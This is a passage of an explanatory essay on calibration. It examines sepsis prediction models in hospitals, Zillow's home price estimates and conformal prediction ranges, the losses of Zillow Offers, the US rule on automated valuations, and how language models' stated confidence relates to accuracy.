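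Hospitals also differ in what they record and when. The revised model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals obtain one sooner than others. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A measurement can also mean different things in different departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that 95% of the clinical variables it examined were statistically associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% were in intensive care. Part of that difference could come from how many patients each department had, because smaller groups yield fewer significant results.

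Changing the definition of sepsis changes the number of cases. Dutta and colleagues applied three to the same visits:

| Definition | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reports by US hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

An average score of 2.9% would match the overall rate under the first definition but be more than double the rate under the second. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, although it was trained on Sepsis-3. A hospital checking whether a score is calibrated has to specify which definition of sepsis it is using.

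### The first weeks of COVID-19

In spring 2020, the mix of hospital patients changed within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 a day, but sepsis alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan's hospital switched off its alerts in April after nurses complained about them.

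Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can't explain the whole increase. If the only change had been that 3,525 patients without alerts stayed at home, there would still have been 953 alerts, and the share would have risen to 14%. The additional alerts must have come from new patients or from changes in the condition or care of the others.

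The study did not test whether the alerts were correct. The new patients may have had a high risk of sepsis, or COVID-19 may have produced the same signs without the same risk. Either could have led to the same number of alerts. Even correct alerts could have been too many for nurses to answer, and the usual response to an alert was designed for bacterial infections.

### The revised model

Epic released the revised model in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems that had done so, using 227,091 hospital visits and the Sepsis-3 definition. To compare the systems, they chose the threshold in each that caught 60% of cases:

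| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, the original model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of those it flagged had sepsis. The revised model was better at every site. It kept most of its advantage, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures.

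Still, the thresholds show that the same score means different things at different hospitals. A score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth, even though all four had adjusted the model to their own patients.

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits and then ran it without showing clinicians the scores. They warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. At every threshold, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

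The expected calibration error for Sepsis-3 was 0.05, which is poor for an event that happens in 2.9% of visits, though it would be good for an image classifier. A forecast of zero for every patient would have an error of only 0.029.

Some of this error may come from counting only each patient's highest score. For example, a perfectly calibrated score might start at 10% for everyone, then either double or drop to zero every hour, with equal chances, until it reaches 80%. The patients whose scores peaked at 40% are those whose scores then dropped to zero, so none of them develops sepsis. The 40% was correct when the software displayed it, but grouping patients by their highest score makes it look far too high.

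The choice of scores also affects the AUC. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the revised model without local training at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUC was 0.86, and about 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they instead checked, for each hour of the stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were right.

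Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. It doesn't count false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off more than eight hours before the onset. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, because they stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its result depends on the time window. Wong and colleagues used a 12-hour window and found that one in every 21 to 35 alerts was correct.

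The benefit of local training by itself remains unclear, because none of these three studies ran the trained and untrained versions side by side. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. The difference between that result and the one at these hospitals may not come from local training, because the two teams pooled the scores differently and studied different patients.

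### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a sepsis alert is supposed to change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 40%, and without extra treatment 40 of them would develop sepsis. Staff respond to the alerts with early antibiotics and prevent half the cases. The records then show 20 cases among these patients, so the score looks twice as high as it should be.

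If the hospital now recalibrates the score to 20%, and its alert threshold is 25%, these patients no longer set off alerts. Staff stop treating them early, and the sepsis rate returns to 40%. Both numbers were correct, but 40% was the risk without early treatment and 20% was the risk with it.

Alerts can also make a score look better than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, an infection counts as suspected when staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both for a patient who would otherwise have received neither. If the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the records will then show a case of sepsis that the model predicted.

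Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the revised model's accuracy in their study. They note that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to earlier ones, and that all four health systems were already using alerts from the original model. This makes a large effect less likely. However, early treatment removes cases from the records and extra cultures add them, so the two distortions could partly cancel out.

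Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham and the hospitals near Boston did, avoids the problem because nobody can act on a score they don't see. Once a hospital relies on the alerts, it can't easily turn them off. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

### Calibration drift and its repair

Calibration drift happens when new treatments, tests and patients widen the gap between a model's scores and the observed frequency of sepsis over months or years. Of the several ways a hospital can watch for drift, counting alerts is the quickest. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* recommends watching for surges in alerts, both to protect staff from overload and to find out whether a shift has made the model less accurate. But drift can also happen while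 the number of alerts stays the same.

Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC and a second measure for every week of their study and found no drift. Both measures depend only on how the model ranks patients, so they can't detect a change of scale, such as every score doubling overnight. To detect that, a hospital has to compare average scores with the share of patients who have sepsis, preferably in several ranges of the score.

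As with rain forecasts, comparing predicted risks with outcomes requires enough cases. A hospital with 2,500 patients a month and a sepsis rate of 3% expects 75 cases, and would soon notice if the number halved. But if only 20 patients a month have a predicted risk of around 50%, the hospital may need a year of data to detect a moderate error in that group.

The usual repair adjusts the scores with two numbers, a and b, fitted to recent patients:

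new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If b is 1, the formula only raises or lowers all the scores together, like the orchard's correction for a changed base rate. If the scores are too extreme, b should be below 1. For example, with a at 0 and b at 0.5, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. A temperature of 2 has the same effect in a two-class image classifier.

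Neither number changes the order of the patients. If the signs of sepsis have changed, the hospital has to retrain the model, which requires more cases. Staff will also have treated some of the recent patients because of earlier alerts, so the hospital should first decide whether to predict the risk with or without that treatment. Wong and colleagues note that this kind of drift has no standard solution.

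### Right overall, wrong for two groups

Recalibrating all patients together can leave large errors in place. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 20%, and 200 of them develop sepsis, so the score is calibrated. Half of these patients are recovering from surgery and half are having chemotherapy:

| | Patients | Score | Sepsis cases | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery | 500 | 20% | 50 | 10% |
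| During chemotherapy | 500 | 20% | 150 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

The score is twice the actual risk for the surgical patients and a third below it for the chemotherapy patients. If the hospital acts at 15%, staff assess 500 surgical patients whose risk is below the threshold. If it acts at 25%, they overlook 500 chemotherapy patients whose risk is above it. No adjustment that uses only the score can fix this, because both groups have the same score. The hospital has to add the type of treatment to the model or recalibrate each group separately.

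Something similar may have happened at the hospitals near Boston. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for patients of all ages. It flagged 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. Of the patients flagged, 22.9% of the younger group had sepsis, compared with 13.7% of the older group. These figures don't prove that the same score meant different risks at different ages, since flagged patients in one group may have had higher scores than those in the other. The 22.9% figure is also uncertain by about 5 points either way, because it rests on only about 19 correctly flagged patients.

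### An alert, a percentage and a ranked list

Suppose four patients on a ward have calibrated risks of 45%, 12%, 11% and 2%, and the alert threshold is 10%. The first three patients trigger identical alerts, which show the nurse that each is above the threshold but not that the first patient's risk is about four times the second's.

Percentages show that difference and let a doctor weigh the risk of sepsis against the harm of unnecessary antibiotics. This works only if the percentages are calibrated. The score runs from 0 to 100, so it is easy to mistake for a percentage even where it isn't one.

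A ranked list shows whom to see first, even if every score is double the true risk, but it doesn't show how far down to go. On a quiet night with risks of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, the list would look the same as before, although none of the patients would set off an alert. Ranking also doesn't correct errors that differ between groups. The surgical and chemotherapy patients would rank equally, despite risks of 10% and 30%.

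## House price estimates and the ranges printed with them

A home's price can take any value, whereas sepsis either occurs or doesn't. A price estimate is therefore almost always off by some amount, and its user needs to know how large the error is likely to be. Some companies print a range beside the estimate for this reason. Anyone with enough sale prices can check how often these ranges contain the actual price. But a company that buys homes based on its own estimates can do much worse than that check suggests, because the homes it ends up buying are not typical of those it valued.

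### From comparable sales to learned models

Estate agents usually value a home by finding a few similar homes that sold nearby and adjusting for the differences. For example, if three such homes sold for $290,000, $300,000 and $325,000, and the agent thinks an extra bathroom in the last one is worth $15,000, the adjusted prices average $300,000. This method requires recent sales of similar homes, and the agent has to judge the value of the bathroom.

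An automated valuation model learns these adjustments from thousands of sales. Most models estimate the price from a home's characteristics, such as its location, size and number of bedrooms (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*). A simple version adds a fixed amount for each characteristic. Many newer ones combine decision trees, which divide homes into smaller and smaller groups and give each final group one price. With trees, the value of a bathroom can depend on the district and the size of the home.

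The American property website Zillow uses a neural network to compute its house price estimate, the Zestimate, from tax records, property listings and facts that owners submit. The network can learn from sales across an area as large as a county, so it can value a home on a street where nothing has sold recently.

These models have no data on much of what a visitor would notice. Hjort and colleagues give the floor plan and the quality of the interior as examples, and add that bidding tactics and the weather around the open house may also affect the price. Zillow says its estimate does not reflect unreported renovations. Two homes with identical records can therefore sell for quite different prices. An inspection might help the model tell such homes apart, but adding more sales with the same kinds of details would not.

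### Listed and unlisted homes

Zillow publishes separate error figures for homes on the market and homes that are not for sale. The national figures below date from July 2025:

| | Listed homes | Unlisted homes |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with an estimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |
| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Estimate within 5% of the sale price | 84.0% | 38.7% |
| Estimate within 10% of the sale price | 95.4% | 62.7% |
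| Estimate within 20% of the sale price | 98.8% | 83.2% |

Half of the estimates are off by no more than the median error. For a home that sells for $300,000, that error is about $5,500 if the home was listed and $21,000 if it was not.

Zillow attributes the gap to the listing, which contains valuable signals about the eventual price. The asking price is probably the most useful signal, since it usually comes from someone who has seen the home. Some of the accuracy for listed homes may therefore be due to the seller's agent rather than the model. After a home has been on the market for a year, Zillow values it as if it were unlisted and warns that the estimate may then differ greatly from the asking price.

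Accuracy also varies by place. For unlisted homes, the median error was 4.27% in Las Vegas, 11.37% in Pittsburgh and 12.03% in Vermont. Zillow says its estimates are more accurate where it has more data. Zillow can compare an estimate with a sale price only when a home sells, so these figures don't measure accuracy for homes that don't sell. An estimate may also affect the sale price. Zillow says it designs Zestimates to track the market, not to drive it, but a seller who bases the asking price on the Zestimate will make the estimate look more accurate.

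### The range beside the estimate

Zillow also gives an Estimated Sale Range, which it predicts will contain the sale price. In its example, an estimate of $260,503 has a range of $226,638 to $307,394, or from 13% below the estimate to 18% above it. Zillow says a wider range generally means a less certain estimate.

The explanation of the range does not give a coverage rate, which is the share of sales that should fall inside the range. As a result, a user can't tell whether to expect one sale in ten or one in three to fall outside it, and nobody can check whether the ranges are calibrated.

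The national error figures give a rough idea of how often the ranges contain the sale price. The range in the example includes every sale price that would put the estimate's error within 10%, but not every price that would put it within 20%. If every unlisted home had a range of this width, between 63% and 83% of the ranges would contain the sale price. For listed homes, the share would be between 95% and 99%. Zillow varies the width from home to home, so the actual shares may differ.

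### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction is a method for producing ranges with a stated coverage rate. It works with any model that estimates prices, and it sets the width from the model's errors on past sales:

1. Keep some past sales aside, and train the model on the others.
2. Estimate the price of each home kept aside, and record how far the estimate is from the actual price.
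3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. With 99 sales and a target of 90% coverage, take the 90th smallest.
4. Add this error to each new estimate to get the top of the range, and subtract it to get the bottom.

If the 90th smallest error is $40,000, a home with an estimate of $300,000 gets a range of $260,000 to $340,000.

The 90th smallest error sets the width because the new home's error joins the other 99 to make 100. If the new sale is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, and so no larger than the error that set the width. With n sales and a permitted miss rate of α, the error that sets the width is in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only eight sales, 90% coverage would require the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the method needs at least nine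 sales.

Even a poor model's ranges contain 90% of prices, because its larger errors make the ranges wider. But the old and new sales must be exchangeable, which means they were equally likely to come in any order. Sales from before and after a sudden rise in prices don't meet this condition.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over homes. If flats make up 80% of sales and houses 20%, ranges that contain 95% of flat prices and only 70% of house prices contain 90% of prices overall. Hjort and colleagues cite a proof that guaranteeing the rate for every possible kind of home would require infinitely wide ranges. The rate is also an average over the possible sets of held-out sales used to set the ranges. With 99 held-out sales, coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1.

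### Ranges for flats in Oslo

Hjort and colleagues tested conformal ranges on 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo in 2016 and 2017. They divided the sales at random into three equal parts, one for training the model, one for setting the widths of the ranges and one for testing, and repeated the experiment 30 times. About 71% of the model's estimates were within 10% of the sale price, and 94% were within 20%.

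All the methods compared came close to the target of 90% coverage, but the widths of their ranges differed. The narrowest ranges came from dividing each error by the estimate before sorting, which made the width a percentage of the price rather than a fixed sum. Their median width was about 32% of the sale price. For a $300,000 home, that would be a range of roughly $252,000 to $348,000.

Adding and subtracting the same sum for every home works badly because the model tends to make larger errors on expensive homes. Average prices were above 5 million kroner in the north-western districts and around 3 million further east. If 90% of estimates in both areas were within 16% of the price, a typical home would need a margin of about 800,000 kroner in the north-west and 480,000 in the east. A single margin for the whole city would be too narrow in the north-west and too wide in the east.

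Hjort and colleagues therefore also set the widths locally, in three ways. They used only errors from the same district, only errors within a kilometre of the home, or a weighting that favoured nearby errors and fell by half at 800 metres. Separate widths for each district gave the most even coverage across districts. When the researchers compared coverage across a grid of small squares instead, the two methods based on distance gave the most even coverage.

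The local widths helped most when the researchers measured errors as fixed sums. They made almost no difference to quantile regression, which trains a model to estimate the low and high ends of the price range directly. The conformal step then widens or narrows that range. Quantile regression already gave fairly even coverage across the city, and Hjort and colleagues judged it the best choice overall. They note that Bastos and Paquette (2024) reached a similar conclusion with prices in San Francisco.

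Coverage in small areas is hard to measure. About half of the grid's 400 squares contained sales, and those squares averaged about 44 test sales each. With so few sales, chance alone typically moves the observed coverage by 4 or 5 percentage points.

The random division also made the test easier than real use. Sales from the same two years went into all three parts, so the old and new sales were exchangeable by design. A bank that values flats today can learn only from earlier sales. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes over time thoroughly. One of them works for Eiendomsverdi, the Norwegian company that supplied the data and funded his doctoral studies.

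### Ranges for a changing market

How to repair the ranges depends on what has changed. For example, ranges that extend 10% either side of the estimate might contain the prices of 95% of flats but only 45% of houses. If 90% of past sales were flats, the ranges contained 90% of all past prices. If a bank applies the same ranges to a set of homes in which half are houses, they will contain only 70% of prices, even though the model values flats and houses as accurately as before.

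If only the mix of homes has changed, reweighting can correct the width. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) developed a conformal version that weights each held-out sale by how common such homes are in the new collection relative to the old one. Here each flat counts as 5/9 of a sale and each house as five. The width is the error at which these weights, added from the smallest error up, reach 90% of the total, which includes the new home's own weight. The ranges become wider because houses have larger errors.

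The bank has to know the new homes' characteristics, but not their prices. It must also assume that prices for each kind of home follow the same pattern as before, so reweighting won't correct for a general fall in prices. As with the blurred photographs, large weights make the result unstable because it then depends on a few old sales.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach, which requires no knowledge of what has changed. It adjusts the ranges according to how often recent ones have missed. For a target of 90% coverage, the method starts with a miss level of 0.10 and updates it after every sale:

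new level = old level + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the price fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast the level adjusts. With γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows it slightly. The level stays constant on average if there are nine hits for every miss.

This works even if prices change unexpectedly. Twelve misses in a row would lower the level from 0.10 to below zero, and the range would then include every possible price until enough hits had raised the level again. With these settings, at most 110 of the first 1,000 prices can fall outside their ranges. But the misses may all come in the same month or from the same kind of home.

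The method also depends on getting each sale price soon after the estimate. A company that resells homes six months after buying them would make half a year of purchases before it saw the first price from a changed market.

### The rise and closure of Zillow Offers

In 2018, Zillow began buying homes to renovate and resell through a service called Zillow Offers. On Zillow's earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had aimed to profit from trading homes without taking a risk on the market (Zillow Group, 2021). It therefore needed to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead, and its target was to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

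The company stopped buying early in the pandemic and resumed in all its markets by August 2020. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives these results:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 5,337 | 15,436 |
| Average selling price | $320,500 | $387,600 |
| Loss before tax of the Homes segment | $320.3 million | $881.5 million |

Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. On 18 October, Zillow announced that it would sign no more purchase contracts that year, citing a shortage of renovation and operating capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) relays a report that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

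On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet finished buying. Zillow Group later reported that the fourth-quarter losses were lower than expected and that the write-down for the whole year was $407.9 million.

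Barton said the company's forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by much more than its models had allowed for. The return per home, before interest, had fallen from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow could have blamed unusual events and adjusted its models, he said, but it would have been naive to assume they would not happen again. The *Form 10-K* also cites capacity limits and other operating problems, which the pandemic and shortages of labour and supplies made worse.

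Price errors account for only part of the losses. The segment lost about $60,000 per home sold in 2020, before the large write-down, and about $57,000 in 2021. Without the write-down, the 2021 loss would have been about $31,000 per home. These amounts include staff, interest and closure costs, and the results of a small title and escrow business. The company was apparently spreading its costs over more homes, but the write-down cancelled most of the benefit.

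### Why accurate estimates did not prevent the losses

When Zillow Offers closed, the Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for listed homes and 7.26% for unlisted ones. This error is the difference between a home's estimated value at the time of the estimate and its sale price. Zillow Offers had the harder task of predicting what a home would sell for months later, after renovation.

The ranges also don't show whether the errors cancel out across many homes. If a company buys 10,000 homes and its estimates miss by about 7% in random directions, its average error is about 0.07%. But if prices end up 5% lower than it forecast, it overpays by about 5% on every home, and buying more homes doesn't reduce the average loss.

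Errors also stop cancelling out if owners accept only offers that are too high. A company might value 100 homes, each worth $300,000, and estimate half of them 5% too high, at $315,000, and half 5% too low, at $285,000. Its estimates are right on average. It offers each owner its estimate, but the owners know what their homes are worth and sell only for that much or more. The company therefore buys the 50 homes it overvalued and pays $15,000 too much for each.

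A check of all 100 estimates would show no bias. The bias appears only among the homes the company buys, and for the same reason a 90% range can contain the actual price less often for those homes than for homes in general. A chess program that picks the move with the highest score may similarly pick one whose score is too high.

This kind of selection becomes more costly when prices fall. If the company keeps offering $315,000 for half of the homes and $285,000 for the other half, the result depends on what the homes are now worth:

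| True value of each home | Homes bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320,000 | 0 | – | – |
| $300,000 | 50 | $15,000 | $750,000 |
| $280,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |

The company buys the most homes when its offers are furthest above their value.

Selection matters less if owners will give up some money for a quick and certain sale. If each owner would accept $20,000 less than the home's true value of $300,000, all 100 would sell and the errors would cancel out. The company could also offer $15,000 less than its estimates. In the original example, where owners insist on the full value, it would then buy the 50 overvalued homes for exactly what they are worth.

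### Market change, pricing policy or selection

The evidence that the market changed is fairly strong. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range where Zillow seems to have been most active. Sales of these homes were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but this annual growth later fell to about 3%. Part of the drop occurred because the May figure was measured against spring 2020, when the pandemic had frozen the market. The figures also count sales, not prices. Still, slower sales would have left Zillow holding homes for longer, and its forecasts could have become less accurate in that time.

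Pricing policy may also have contributed, if Zillow raised its offers to buy more homes. It had a motive, since Barton said the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* puts its purchases in the second quarter at 3,800, and they rose to 9,680 in the third. But purchases would also rise if the market weakened while the offers stayed the same, as in the table above. Zillow Group says in the *Form 10-K* that it overpaid unintentionally, which could be true even if it had chosen to leave itself less room for error.

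Selection probably affected Zillow Offers too, although the company reported nothing that measures it. On the earnings call, Barton said only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. With so few acceptances, selection could have been strong. But some owners may have refused for reasons unrelated to the price, or accepted because they needed to move quickly.

The return per home was well above target in the second quarter and far below it two quarters later. A forecasting error that affected most homes at once fits that reversal better than selection, which can't explain it alone. Selection would have made the error more expensive, because higher offers would have increased both the number of purchases and the loss on each.

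Comparing the homes that Zillow bought with those whose owners refused its offers would help separate these explanations. If the refused homes later sold for more than Zillow's estimates and the purchased ones for less, selection was a cause. If both groups sold for less, the forecasts were too high for the whole market. Offers above Zillow's estimates would suggest that pricing policy was a cause.

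### The US rule on automated valuations

American lenders also use automated valuations to check whether a home is worth enough to secure a mortgage. A federal rule on the quality of these valuations took effect on 1 October 2025. Six agencies adopted the rule, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which published its notice as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024).

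The rule applies to companies that issue mortgages and to those that package mortgages for sale to investors. It defines a valuation model as any computerised model that these companies use to value a consumer's main home as security for a mortgage (Mayer Brown, *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note*, 2025). It also covers business loans secured by such a home (Bunting and Brown, *Final AVM Rule Affects Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Issuers*). A Zestimate that a homeowner looks up out of curiosity does not meet the definition, and neither would an estimate that a company uses only to buy homes for itself.

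Compliance Alliance's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* lists what the companies' policies and control systems must do:

- make the estimates highly dependable
- guard against tampering with the data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- include tests and reviews of randomly chosen valuations
- follow the laws against discrimination

None of these standards sets a maximum error or the share of sale prices that must fall within the ranges. A lender could use the random tests to measure both, preferably for each district and type of home.

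The standard on conflicts of interest matters because a lender can select overestimates too. Suppose a loan officer who earns a commission on each loan gets independent valuations of a $300,000 home from three models and uses the highest. If each valuation is equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low, the chance that at least one is too high is seven in eight. The officer's figure will be $11,250 too high on average, even though each model is unbiased. To detect the problem, the lender would have to test the valuations its officers used, because testing each model separately would not reveal it.

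## How sure language models say they are of their answers

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in words, whereas a valuation model gives a price that anyone can later compare with the sale price. There are several ways to get a number for how likely a language model's answer is to be right, and they often give different results.

### Token probability, agreement and verbalized confidence

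A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Anyone with access to a language model's internal numbers can see the probability it gave to each token of an answer. These probabilities are easy to interpret when the whole answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test, but in longer answers they mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can name the capital of France by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

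Agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem. Researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and use the largest group's share as the measure of confidence. Verbalized confidence is simpler still, because the user asks the model how sure it is. The model generates that number the same way it generates any other text.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. With invented numbers, the three signals might be:

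| Signal | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Chance that the answer begins with "Canberra" | 30% |
| Agreement | 35 of 50 answers name Canberra, in any wording | 70% |
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes that it is 95% sure | 95% |

The first two numbers are consistent with each other, since many of the answers that name Canberra begin with "The" or "It".

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal a guess that would look like a fact in a single answer, because the answers may differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model may repeat the same misconception every time,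 just as all the members of an ensemble can share an error.

Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers that five open models gave to questions from four collections, and measured the typical token probability of each answer in different contexts. It averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average was below the share of right answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, changing the context changed whether token probability or verbalized confidence looked better calibrated. This may be one reason earlier comparisons of the two reached opposite conclusions.

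### Why pretraining can calibrate a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities for tokens. It is less obvious why the model's stated confidence in its answers should match how often they are right.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then improve its score by giving that answer less often on such questions. If it lowered the probability from 0.7 to 0.6 and raised the other answers in proportion, its average loss per question would fall by

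0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Training looks for changes that lower the loss, so it should tend to remove the gap.

This change is difficult because the model has to make it one token at a time. To give fewer answers that mean Paris, it has to adjust the probabilities of "Paris", "It's" and "The" before it has written anything. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, whose result the model can't predict without working through the steps.

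Nakkiran and colleagues have proved some of the links in this argument:

- **Proved:** a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.
- **Partly proved:** if a model can predict its own final answer at every point while writing, the adjustment requires only a small addition to the model. This shows that a simple adjustment exists, but not that training will find it.
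- **Assumed:** pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. There is a proof only of a weaker statement.

The evidence for the whole argument is therefore experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models of very different sizes, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and compared the level of agreement among them with how often the most common answer was right.

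| | Short answer or one sentence | Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

Even base models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they answered fewer questions correctly. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict a model's answers from the question alone. In five models of different sizes, the better the add-on predicted the answers, the better calibrated the model was, which is consistent with the theory.

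The underconfidence in step-by-step reasoning comes from taking the most common answer. Suppose that on every problem 60% of the attempts reach the right answer, and the other 40% give many different wrong answers. The most common answer is then right every time, but only 60% of the attempts agree on it.

Image classifiers also learn from the logarithmic score, yet many are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls, and Guo and colleagues observed that the probabilities can get worse during that time.

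Good calibration does not prevent a base model from giving false answers. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of cases seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would spread its answers over the whole year, so any single date it gave would probably be wrong.

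### How later training undoes it

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by training it further. Part of this training teaches the model to imitate example answers and still uses the logarithmic score. Other parts reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as right. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained on example answers was better calibrated than the one that had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

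Rewarding a model for right answers makes it appear surer than it should. Suppose its best guess has a 60% chance of being right and its second-best guess a 40% chance. The logarithmic score is best if the model gives the two answers in those proportions. If training instead gives one point per right answer, the same proportions would average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points per question, while always giving the best guess would average 0.60. Training therefore pushes the agreement among the model's repeated answers towards 100%, although its best guess is still right only 60% of the time.

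Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI published in 2023. The charts show that OpenAI's model GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this kind of training and noticeably less so after it.

Chatbots also differ from base models in that their input follows a conversation format, with markers for the user's and the model's turns. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the format from that of the training. They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using the probabilities of the answer letters. The averages for the six models were:

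| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, without the conversation format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, with the conversation format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Most of the harm to calibration came from the training that turned the base models into chatbots. It made the Brier score worse even though the models gave more right answers. The size of the effect varied greatly. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model.

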